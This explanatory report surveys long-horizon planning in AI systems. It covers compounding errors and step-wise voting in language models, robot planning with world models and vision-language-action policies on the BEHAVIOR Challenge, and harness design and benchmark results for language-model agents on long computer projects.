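Here q is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct, and c measures the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the error rate rises from 1 per cent at the first step to about 2.7 per cent at step 100. These values are illustrative because the study did not fit the formula to data.

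Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a perfect run. But it makes recovery less likely, so a system that repairs 90 per cent of its errors early in a task may repair fewer later.

Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers. Deleting the history helped the models that didn't reason in writing, but telling them to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Chen and colleagues similarly report that self-correction is unreliable without outside evidence.

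The researchers also measured how many additions a model could make in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in every 9,800 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet one in every 1,900. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six additions.

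This test is easier than most long tasks in that a model can add the numbers in any order and doesn't have to choose between actions. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

### A million moves without an error

Running a model several times on a whole sum and taking the commonest answer helped Sinha and colleagues only slightly. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, voted on every step instead. Their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that is not a reasoning model, and worked like this:

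1. A new call to the model receives the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next call.

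If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct answer wins by k votes with probability

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ]

At p = 0.999, close to the accuracy the researchers measured for short answers, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one step in a billion, which gives a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle. The chance would be 35 per cent with a lead of two votes and effectively zero with no voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

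Voting works less well when different calls tend to make the same mistake. One step needed 18 rounds before an answer won. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### Why MAKER needs separate, checkable steps

In Tower of Hanoi, the positions of the disks are the whole state, so a new model call can continue from any point without the earlier history. Leaving out that history also prevents self-conditioning. In the office move, by contrast, the right decision in week eight may depend on a remark in an email from week two, and somebody would have to know that the remark mattered to pass it on.

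Separating the steps also makes voting affordable. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, so few answers would be completely correct that the expected cost would be more than ten thousand times higher.

The system must also detect when two answers agree. MAKER's strategy allows only one correct next move, so the program can look for exact matches, but two equally good letters to a landlord would hardly ever match word for word. The correct answer must also be more common than any wrong one. Fifty calls that all lack the same fact about the installer's backlog could produce the same bad decision, and the vote would make that decision look more reliable than it is. An independent check, like the plan verifiers used for formal problems, could catch such shared errors if someone can write one.

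Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test execution, and they supplied the strategy. They also report promising early results on multiplying long numbers with a version that divides the task into steps itself. MAKER is strong evidence that a model's error rate need not limit the length of the tasks it can complete, as long as they divide into steps like these.

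### Learning to connect steps

A model that has to find its own plan must learn to connect steps as well as perform them. How commercial models learn this is hard to study because their training data is secret. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models from scratch on invented crafting tasks, in which the model combines materials into new items until it makes the requested one. Short tasks took one to five steps, middle ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

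Models trained only on short tasks solved 93 per cent of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but only 0.8 per cent of middle tasks and no long ones. Compounding error can't explain so large a drop. The average success rate per attempt was 90 per cent on short tasks and 0.4 per cent on middle tasks. If the short tasks averaged three steps, the formula would predict about 78 per cent on seven-step tasks. The models had learned the individual steps but not how to put longer sequences together.

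Adding 5 per cent of the available middle-length examples greatly improved success on middle-length tasks, to 52 per cent over eight attempts. Long tasks needed more training, with success at only 2.7 per cent after training on all the short and middle-length examples. Adding 5 per cent of the long examples raised this to 11 per cent, and adding half of them raised it to 79 per cent.

Training models to write out how each action would change the state also helped, particularly on long tasks, where it raised success by 43 percentage points. But when two-thirds of the solution patterns in the training data were suboptimal, success on medium-length and long tasks fell almost to zero. Some of that fall may come from the limit of 20 steps per attempt, which leaves little room for detours on a long task.

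Men and colleagues also compared two kinds of further training. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, scores only whole attempts, which makes credit assignment difficult. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model to assess every token of the student's own attempts. Distillation worked over a wider range of task lengths and data quality than GRPO, provided the teacher was very good and used the same underlying recipes as the student.

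These were small artificial worlds with fixed recipes. They show that a model can know every step and still be unable to plan, but they don't show how much training on long tasks a commercial model needs.

### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (2026) tests how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. It measures this as a time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour.

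Researchers later gave the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. They put its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That estimate is very uncertain because the tasks were too easy to show where Astra would fail. It scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the test sets. The usual calculation gave a time horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers lowered that figure by adding ten imaginary test sets, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them.

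Results on individual tests are more informative. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, on a test where GPT-5.5 scored 63 per cent. On the Tower of London, a planning puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi, Astra scored 70 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 37. But Astra's time horizon on that puzzle was only about 20 seconds, and it solved just 31 per cent of Sudoku puzzles. Astra can evidently follow a fairly long chain of steps without writing anything down, but it is much weaker when it also has to work out the steps.

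## Robots that plan physical tasks with learned world models

A robot tidying a kitchen has no exact moves like those in the Tower of Hanoi, where a program can take a vote on each move before making it. "Put the mug in the cupboard" is one step of a plan, but the robot carries it out as hundreds of small movements, and a slip in any of them can make it drop the mug.

### Why a kitchen is hard to plan for

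The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a Stanford-based contest in simulated housework, illustrates how large these planning problems can be. Its robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms, and it receives 30 commands a second, each made up of 23 numbers. Human operators needed about six minutes for an average task, or more than 10,000 commands. Even if each number had only ten possible values, there would be 10²³ possible commands at every step.

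Small errors in many of those commands hardly matter, since a slightly crooked path still reaches the sink. Errors matter more when the robot makes contact with an object. A gripper that arrives a centimetre too far to the left may knock the mug over instead of lifting it.

The robot also sees little of the room, and cupboard doors hide what is behind them. The team that won the 2025 contest points out in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* that many moments look alike. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the milk goes in, so a policy that relies on the current image can't tell whether to open it.

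Practicing physical tasks is slow even in simulation. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran six simulators on one graphics card, each at about 5.5 steps a second, less than a fifth of real-time speed. Running each of the 100 tasks ten times took about 20 hours on eight machines.

*Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks* tested standard reinforcement learning methods on robot tasks where the best choice depends on rewards thousands of steps away, and found that discounting often led to choices that neglected long-term effects.

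A robot cannot undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, and it can fix others only if it has learned how. The contest's demonstrations contain almost no examples of recovering from mistakes, and Larchenko and colleagues report that many attempts end after a single failed grasp.

### Symbolic steps and checked motions

The oldest of the three main designs is task and motion planning. A planner like those for Blocksworld first chooses symbolic steps, such as opening the cupboard, picking up the mug and putting it inside. For each step, a second program looks for a grip, an arm position the robot can reach and a path that hits nothing. If a jug blocks every path, the second program returns that to the planner as a new fact, and the planner might then move the jug first.

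This design can detect that a plan is physically impossible before the robot moves. But it needs accurate shapes and positions for the objects, and like any planner that works from a written description, it can't handle problems the description leaves out, such as a drawer that sticks.

SayCan, which Google introduced in 2022, used a language model to choose the steps. The robot had a fixed list of trained skills, each with a short description in words, and the system gave each skill a score:

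score = probability that the skill is a useful next step × probability that it will succeed from here

The language model scored each skill's usefulness by rating its description as the next line of a plan. The score for success came from a value estimate that the robot had learned along with the skill. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 for usefulness but 0.05 for success, for a product of 0.03. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. It then adds that step to the text and scores the list again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

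Google tested SayCan on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. The system did not predict how a skill would change the kitchen, so strictly speaking it was a policy for choosing skills and did little planning.

### Vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action policy goes from camera images and an instruction to motor commands in one system. The best-known examples are the π models from the company Physical Intelligence. They join a network trained on images and text to a smaller "action expert", which generates a short run of movements by a method called flow matching. In training, the program takes a demonstrated run of actions, a, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

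noisy actions = t × ε + (1 − t) × a

The expert learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the real actions to the noise. To generate actions, it starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches a usable sequence of movements. This suits tasks that can be done well in several ways. If half the demonstrators grip a mug from the left and half from the right, a network trained to predict the average action would drive the gripper into the middle.

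In a long task, a robot has to choose each step and generate the movements to carry it out. π0.5, released in 2025, does both with one model, which first writes the step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses a separate model for each.

Larchenko and colleagues built their contest entry on π0.5. They had the model estimate which stage of the task it had reached and tracked progress by a vote over its estimates. In 2025 they had defined stages by cutting each demonstration into equal slices of time. They found that, on average, only half of the images in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026 they defined 413 stages from annotated skills, with two to nine stages per task.

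Those stages indicate a task's horizon better than its 10,000 commands do, although a single stage can include repeated steps, such as picking up several toys in turn. A robot often can't correct a bad grasp, whereas the plasma controller could correct a wrong voltage almost at once.

### One planning cycle in a learned world model

Systems of the third kind learn to predict the effects of their actions. The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn a world model from experience and then train a policy on the model's predictions, so they need much less practice in the real world. The trained policy does no search when it acts. In 2022 researchers at Berkeley used Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, without a simulator.

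V-JEPA 2, from Meta, uses search. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. The network had to predict the hidden parts' features, which are the lists of numbers the encoder would produce for them. They then trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. It predicts the features of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and an action. Each action is seven numbers that specify changes in the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open. As with MuZero's hidden state, the features don't have to reproduce the picture.

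The user gives the robot its goal as a photograph. One planning cycle then goes like this:

1. The encoder converts the goal photograph and the current camera image into features.
2. The program samples 800 possible action sequences at random.
3. The predictor computes the features that each sequence would lead to.
4. The program scores each sequence by its *energy*, the total difference between the predicted features and the goal's features. Lower is better.
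5. It samples again from around the best sequences, and after ten rounds it takes the average of the distribution it has reached.
6. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and starts again.

In symbols, the program looks for the actions that minimise

energy = ‖ P(actions; arm position, current features) − goal features ‖₁

where P is the predictor and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. Each cycle took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

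### V-JEPA 2 on real arms

Assran and colleagues tested the system on real robot arms at tables in two laboratories that do not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action policy that they had trained further on the same robot data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
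| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though placing a box requires grasping it. Either the tests differed in difficulty or 20 trials are too few to trust the exact rates. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Octo dates from 2024, so beating it is little evidence of how the system would compare with newer policies.

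They also tried planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took four minutes per action and failed every pick-and-place trial. But it had only 80 samples per round, so the comparison is better evidence of how slow video generation is than of which model predicts better.

In that comparison, which covered the second laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead, and one action could move the gripper about 13 centimetres at most. A one-step planner can't plan to fetch a cup before moving to the destination, because moving the empty gripper straight there might make the scene look more like the final photograph. The researchers therefore did the long-range planning for pick-and-place themselves, as people had for the plasma controller, by supplying two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program worked toward the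 first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four.

### How prediction errors grow

Looking further ahead would reduce the need for extra photographs, but Assran and colleagues found that predictions become less accurate when the predictor has to work from its own earlier output. In a simple model of this, each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by L:

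error after T steps = ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

With invented values of 1 millimetre for ε and 1.2 for L, the error grows from about 7 millimetres after five steps, which a gripper can tolerate, to about 19 centimetres after twenty, which is too much.

Replanning after every action helps because the new camera image replaces the predicted state with the real one. Subgoals help because each needs only a short prediction, and they also shrink the search. If the robot had just ten options at each of 18 steps, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences, but splitting the task into subgoals of four, ten and four steps leaves about ten billion. Neither method helps after a mistake the robot can't reverse, such as pushing a cup off the table.

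### LeCun's design and direct policies

Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2, set out the case for this kind of system in 2022. He argued that robots can't collect enough experience of their own, but video is plentiful, so a machine should learn how the world behaves mostly by watching. He also argued that it should predict features instead of pixels, because much of any scene is unpredictable. It could then predict the path of a moving object without predicting the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from generating the future to predicting its relevant parts. LeCun's final argument was that a system with a world model can pursue a new goal without a new reward or new demonstrations, which the arm trials support on a small scale.

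V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive, so LeCun's design has the same weakness he attributes to language models: errors accumulate from one prediction to the next. Taking a new image after every action prevents much of this accumulation, but a language-model agent gets the same benefit by reading the result of each command.

Direct policies are far faster than planning with a world model. Larchenko and colleagues' policy took about 0.12 seconds to generate 30 commands, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose one movement. A direct policy also doesn't need to predict accurately how a full bin bag will sag, as long as it can copy movements that worked on similar bags. But it needs many demonstrations (200 for each BEHAVIOR task) and has little to guide it when something happens that the demonstrators never faced.

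The two designs have started to merge. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, used a world action model, a network trained to generate future video and robot actions together. Their version, based on Cosmos 3, produces about two seconds of movement at a time. It generates five candidates and either combines them or picks the one most like the others. It barely uses its world model to plan, because it never scores the candidates by how close their predicted results come to the goal.

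Skipping video prediction at run time may reduce performance less than one would expect. He, Ye and colleagues cite experiments on a similar system, Fast-WAM, in which leaving video prediction out of training reduced performance more than leaving it out at run time. MuZero's tree search also gave most of its benefit during training.

### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and included 1,950 hours of demonstrations. The main measure is the Q-score, which the contest's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's subgoals that the robot achieves. The organisers tested the leading entries on hidden versions of the tasks.

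| Entry | Year and number of tasks | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 2025, 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star (1st) | 2026, 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001, by He, Ye and colleagues (2nd) | 2026, 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber (3rd) | 2026, 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse (4th) | 2026, 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |

The improvement also appears on the 50 tasks from 2025, so easier tasks don't explain it. On the public test versions of those tasks, He, Ye and colleagues measured a completion rate of 38.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for the previous year's winner. The 2026 robots also had less time, one and a half times the human average instead of twice.

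Better execution of single skills seems to have helped IF1001 more than better tracking of the plan. Its basic policy completed 21.3 per cent of tasks in the team's own tests. Extra training for separate groups of tasks raised this to 26.9 per cent. Adding specialised versions for picking, placing, opening and closing, and choosing the best settings for each task, raised it to 38.1 per cent. Replacing a simple clock with a learned estimate of the current stage added only 1.7 percentage points. The team didn't test every change separately, so this comparison is rough.

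Much of the remaining problem was unreliability. He, Ye and colleagues also scored each test case by the best result from any of their evaluations. The completion rate on this very generous measure was 79.5 per cent, so some version of the system had succeeded at least once on most of the cases.

A robot can get a respectable Q-score without completing the task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a score of 0.464 for cleaning up a desk, although none of the ten attempts fully succeeded.

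### Language models at the controls

Some of the newest systems use a general language model for the whole task. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra because their own policy did badly on them. Astra had three tools. One returned camera images and the robot's state, one gave the position of every pixel, and one moved the robot towards a stated goal, such as a new position for the gripper. Before the test, Astra practised each task on other versions of the same rooms. It could save the scene before a difficult part, attempt that part, check which goals it had met and return to the saved scene. It then wrote instructions for later copies of itself.

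Astra's average Q-score on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. The researchers had picked tasks where the policy was weak and where Astra had usually done better in trials, so the gap overstates Astra's general advantage. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) avoids that selection by covering all 100 tasks. Astra completed 37 with one attempt at each, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 28 and 47 per cent. He, Ye and colleagues report that it used an average of more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

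Another approach, which needs fewer resources, has a language model choose the steps and a trained policy carry out the movements. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared three systems on five BEHAVIOR tasks, with 20 matched attempts at each. π0.5 alone completed 7 per cent. An existing system with the language model Kimi K3 as planner completed 14 per cent, and a new one with the same planner completed 37 per cent. How well a model appears to plan evidently depends a great deal on the system that carries out its instructions.

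*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests planning without a robot, by asking models questions about images of physical scenes. Of the 28 models that answered its 699 questions, Qwen3.8-Max did best, with 75 per cent right overall and 81.7 per cent on multi-step planning. It got only 38 per cent on keeping count of objects across a series of images, which a robot must do when it leaves a room and comes back. Kimi K3 scored 10 per cent on planning how to rearrange objects. These scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

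Some claims made for language models are not true of every task. *RoboHarness* (2026) claims in its full title that a simple harness outperforms direct policies and world action models. The harness had a Q-score of 0.87 on picking up rubbish, against 0.82 for the best policy, but it scored 0.40 on turning on a radio, where the 2025 runner-up had scored 1.00. There were five attempts at each task, with instructions that a person had written for it.

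### Simulated kitchens and real ones

All of these BEHAVIOR results come from simulation, which shares several of the conditions that make games easy. The simulated kitchen does not change while Astra works out its next move, and agents can restart practice from any saved moment. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents had 128 practice episodes for each of six hard household tasks. Any of these episodes could have broken something in a real house. The simulator also supplies almost perfect measurements. In checks by Larchenko and colleagues, Astra's position tool was never off by more than about a thousandth of a millimetre, and they say getting this tool right mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

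Newer tests mostly stay in simulation too. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* introduced a test with ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and is then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice. A month earlier, the company had previewed a test with physical arms in its laboratory.

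Evidence from homes is more limited. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in a few real houses that were not in its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. V-JEPA 2 was tested on real robot arms, but only at laboratory tables, where people set out the objects and supplied photographs of each subgoal.

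## Language-model agents on long computer projects

An agent that works on a computer acts through commands, clicks and typed text, which are much more predictable than a robot gripper's movements. Long projects are still difficult because the files and web services involved hold more information than the agent can read at once, other people keep changing them, and some actions, such as paying an invoice, are hard to reverse.

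### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions by running a loop. Suppose the office manager asks an agent to furnish the new premises for forty people, with three conditions: spend no more than £20,000, have everything delivered by 12 June, and buy only new items. Each turn of the loop has four stages:

1. **Observe.** The harness gives the model the request, the record of earlier steps and the latest result, such as a web page of desks.
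2. **Reason.** The model writes out what to do next, perhaps checking whether the seller has forty of the cheapest desk.
3. **Call a tool.** The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the harness carries it out by opening a page, running a program or sending an email.
4. **Record.** The harness adds the command and its result to the record, and the loop starts again.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can't take account of anything that the harness leaves out of its text. But including everything is expensive. If each step adds k tokens and the model rereads the whole record every time, then over n steps it reads

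k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, that is about 5 million tokens for 100 steps and 500 million for 1,000 steps. Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, but a long enough record eventually exceeds the model's context length. Tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, need an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens.

### What a harness adds

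Harnesses for long tasks add several parts to the basic loop:

- A **written plan** lists finished and outstanding steps. The model rereads and updates it as the work goes on.
- **Summarised context** replaces the older part of the record with a shorter version when the record gets too long.
- **External memory** stores notes and results in files or a database. It helps only if the agent later looks for the right thing.
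- **Subagents** are separate runs of a model, each with its own record and one part of the job. They keep the main record short, but each one has only the information that the main agent passes on.
- **Checks and retries** test the result of a step and return any error to the model for another attempt.

A harness can also restrict what the agent does. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes constraints and permissions among the things a harness manages. The office manager's harness might, for example, block any payment until a person approves it.

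These additions can be expensive. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), many-hour runs in which several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol build a whole program cost about $500 on average. A run that ends when the agent considers the program finished costs less than $20.

### How an agent can lose "buy only new items"

The agent filters its first search to show only new desks, orders forty and moves on to lamps and cabinets. By step 150 the record is too long, so the harness has the model summarise it: "Desks, lamps and cabinets ordered. Still needed: 40 chairs. £6,000 left. Deliver by 12 June." The summary keeps the budget and the date because recent steps used them, but it omits the condition that items be new.

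The main agent then asks a subagent to find forty chairs for under £6,000 by 12 June. The subagent finds refurbished chairs at half the usual price, which meet every instruction it has. A final check confirms that the order matches the plan on quantity, price and date, and the forty refurbished chairs arrive on 11 June.

The harness could have prevented this by keeping the original request outside the summary, copying it into the subagent's instructions, or checking the order against the request rather than the plan. Relying on good summaries is risky in a long run. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the condition, the condition has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten summaries. Even with the exact words, the agent still has to decide whether a chair advertised as "open box" is new.

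Many of the rules an agent must follow don't appear in the request. HANDBOOK.md, a test from Surge AI, puts these rules, such as when an invoice needs a second signature, in company handbooks dozens of pages long. The agent has to find the relevant rules and keep applying them across files, email and other tools.

Direct evidence shows that agents lose requirements, but also suggests that preventing the loss may not help much. *Take It From Here* (Zhao Chen, 2026) gave coding agents the full history of a software project and asked them to make a further change. Across 37 changes and six combinations of model and harness, the agents delivered a complete result only 4.95 per cent of the time. None of the combinations produced fully correct sets of requirements, and in one case an agent recovered earlier constraints but then omitted them while adding the new request.

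When Zhao Chen supplied the correct requirements, the share of complete deliveries rose only to 8.11 per cent. The software still built successfully in 96 per cent of cases, and its existing features passed their tests in 91 per cent, but the requested change passed its tests in only 9 per cent. The agents on these projects therefore had most difficulty making the change, even with an accurate description of it.

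### Tree search and irreversible actions

The basic loop commits to one action at a time. A harness could instead use tree search, but it would need either a way to return to an earlier state or a model that predicts the result of each action without executing it.

Returning to an earlier state is easy on a test machine. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a test that runs each task in a virtual Mac. Each virtual machine starts in about 30 seconds and stores only its differences from a shared original. A task with three options at each of five steps has 243 possible paths, and starting a new virtual machine for each would take about two hours in sequence, or much less if many ran at once.

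The harness must also choose the best branch. It can run tests on software, but for a half-furnished office it would probably have to use a language model to estimate each branch's value. The more branches it compares this way, the more likely it is to choose one that the model has overrated.

A larger obstacle is that the agent can't restore the manager's bank to an earlier state. It can restore its own files, but it can't unsend an email or make a supplier put a chair back in stock. The agent can avoid that danger by predicting the result of a payment instead of making it, but a language model can't predict facts it can't observe, such as how many chairs remain in the warehouse.

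The agent can still search the reversible part of a task. It might fill three shopping baskets with different chairs, compare delivery dates and total prices, and then pay for one. Payment needs more care because, if the page stops responding, trying again could duplicate the order. The agent should first check whether the order went through. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that covers computers, phones and websites, reports an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another agent made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left another out.

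*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated email, calendar and document services because changes to live ones may be irreversible. Agents' mistakes in these simulations harm no one, but the simulations are more predictable than real services.

### Complete projects in HandsOffBench

In the most demanding of these tests, *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), agents work on whole projects. Chua collected 32 everyday projects from people with different backgrounds and recreated them in a simulated world. The agents could use 70 web applications, 194 services that keep a record of earlier changes, and environments for running code. Later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. An average of 195 criteria per project determine whether the final state and the agent's files are correct.

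The strongest model fully completed 31.5 per cent of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5 per cent with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project.

The lack of completed projects adds little information beyond the subtask scores. If a project had only five subtasks and success on each were independent, an agent that completed 38.5 per cent of subtasks would finish the whole project less than 1 per cent of the time, and would probably finish none of 32 projects.

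Comparing the same subtasks in two settings is more informative. Chua had agents do some of the subtasks separately from their projects and scored them by the same criteria. The agents did substantially worse on these subtasks inside a complete project. In the office move, one subtask might be to order chairs that fit the desks. The instructions for a separate task could include the desk height, but inside the project the agent would need to know the height of the desks it had ordered hundreds of steps earlier.

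Because the work and the scoring stay the same, harder subtasks can't explain the difference. The agent may instead have ordered the wrong desks, lost the measurement, or used up its steps before reaching the chairs. Better memory would fix only the lost measurement.

Some recorded failures may also be scoring errors. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) audited 150 runs that five earlier tests had scored as failures, and found that 15.3 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. Most errors came from scoring programs that rejected a correct result, and the rest from broken tasks. If the same share of failed subtasks in HandsOffBench had been wrongly scored, the best score would rise from 38.5 to about 48 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, because the audit didn't include HandsOffBench.

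### Lengthening tasks in HORIZON

HORIZON, from April 2026, lengthens tasks in controlled increments to find where agents begin to fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the fewest effective actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of eight, even if an agent takes fifty actions. Under this definition, a task doesn't look longer because an agent repeatedly fails at an easy step.

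The researchers lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into one task:

H*(s) = H*(original task) + Δ(s)

Here s is the level of extension and Δ(s) is the number of added actions. For operating-system tasks, each level usually adds one or two permission checks. For database tasks, each level may add two or three filtering operations.

Breadth extension joins several independent tasks:

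H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s)

The last term, ε(s), is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking earlier results. Wang and colleagues apply this method to websites and simulated robots. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes may have to check that they are still standing before it lines up spheres.

Joining tasks lengthens the list of actions but does not necessarily make many of them depend on one another. Success on the whole set is also bound to fall, because the chances of failure compound even if the length of the run does not affect any single task. HandsOffBench's comparison avoids this compounding problem by scoring the same subtask in both settings.

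Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. They report that performance fell sharply as tasks became longer, but the task length at which this happened depended on the setting. For example, a robot agent that can reliably move one cube fails completely when a task needs three steps in a row, while web agents can handle a similar number of steps.

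They sorted the failures into seven types, and a single run could have several:

- **Environment:** the agent misses a change or an error, such as a command that failed because it lacked permission.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent follows only part of it.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats a guess as a fact, for example that every database table has a column for the creation date.
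- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished.
- **History error accumulation:** earlier mistakes cause later ones.
- **Memory limitation:** the system can't keep or retrieve the information it needs.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent loses a constraint, as with "buy only new items".

A language model assigned these labels, because reading thousands of long records by hand would take too much time. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 40 runs, using a measure called kappa:

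κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.84 between the model judge and people, but only 0.61 between two people. The judge seems to work reasonably well, but 40 runs are little more than 1 per cent of the total and too few to establish how common each of the seven failure types is. The lower agreement between people suggests that the types are hard to tell apart. For example, the forty used chairs could count as a memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting or a planning error.

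### Whether better models would be enough

Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. They concluded that scaling up base models will not be enough without better methods for planning, memory and control during a run. Qian's audit provides some independent support for the finding about planning. Among the genuine failures in that audit, planning mistakes and failures to check results outnumbered mistakes in carrying out individual actions.

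The conclusion about base models doesn't follow from this. The kinds of mistakes that GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, make don't show how a stronger model would do on the same tasks. Planning depends partly on the model, so a better model may make fewer planning errors with the same harness. For example, when neither had tools, GPT-5 solved about ten times as many of the formal planning problems as GPT-4.1.

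A proper test would run several generations of models in one harness and measure whether the sharp fall moves to longer tasks. HandsOffBench shows that the frontier models it tested in late 2026 were not enough, even with fuller harnesses, but it doesn't rule out that better models would help.

### Discovering hidden rules in UltraHorizon

HORIZON's tasks mostly state what the agent has to do. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues instead put agents in three environments with hidden rules and ask them to work out the rules by experiment, which makes partial observability central to the test. Agents make more than 60 tool calls on average in the standard version. In the longest version, they make more than 400 and process over 200,000 tokens.

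Human participants scored much higher than the agents. Luo and colleagues identified eight types of error and traced them to two main causes: gaps in the models' basic abilities and what they call "in-context locking", in which an agent becomes stuck in a pattern set by its own earlier text.

For example, suppose a supplier rejects every order above £5,000 without giving a reason. An agent whose first two orders fail might decide that the company's card is faulty and spend the next fifty steps on that problem. Ordering a single chair would show that the card works. Like the manager's telephone call to the installer, that order is useful mainly for the information it provides. An agent with fifty steps of notes about a faulty card may be less likely to place it, much as models in the running-total experiment became less accurate after a series of wrong answers.

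*UltraHorizon* reports that simple scaling did not solve the problem. But its test is older than GPT-6 Astra, since *AgencyBench* had already listed the test in January 2026, so the gap between people and the newest models may be smaller now.

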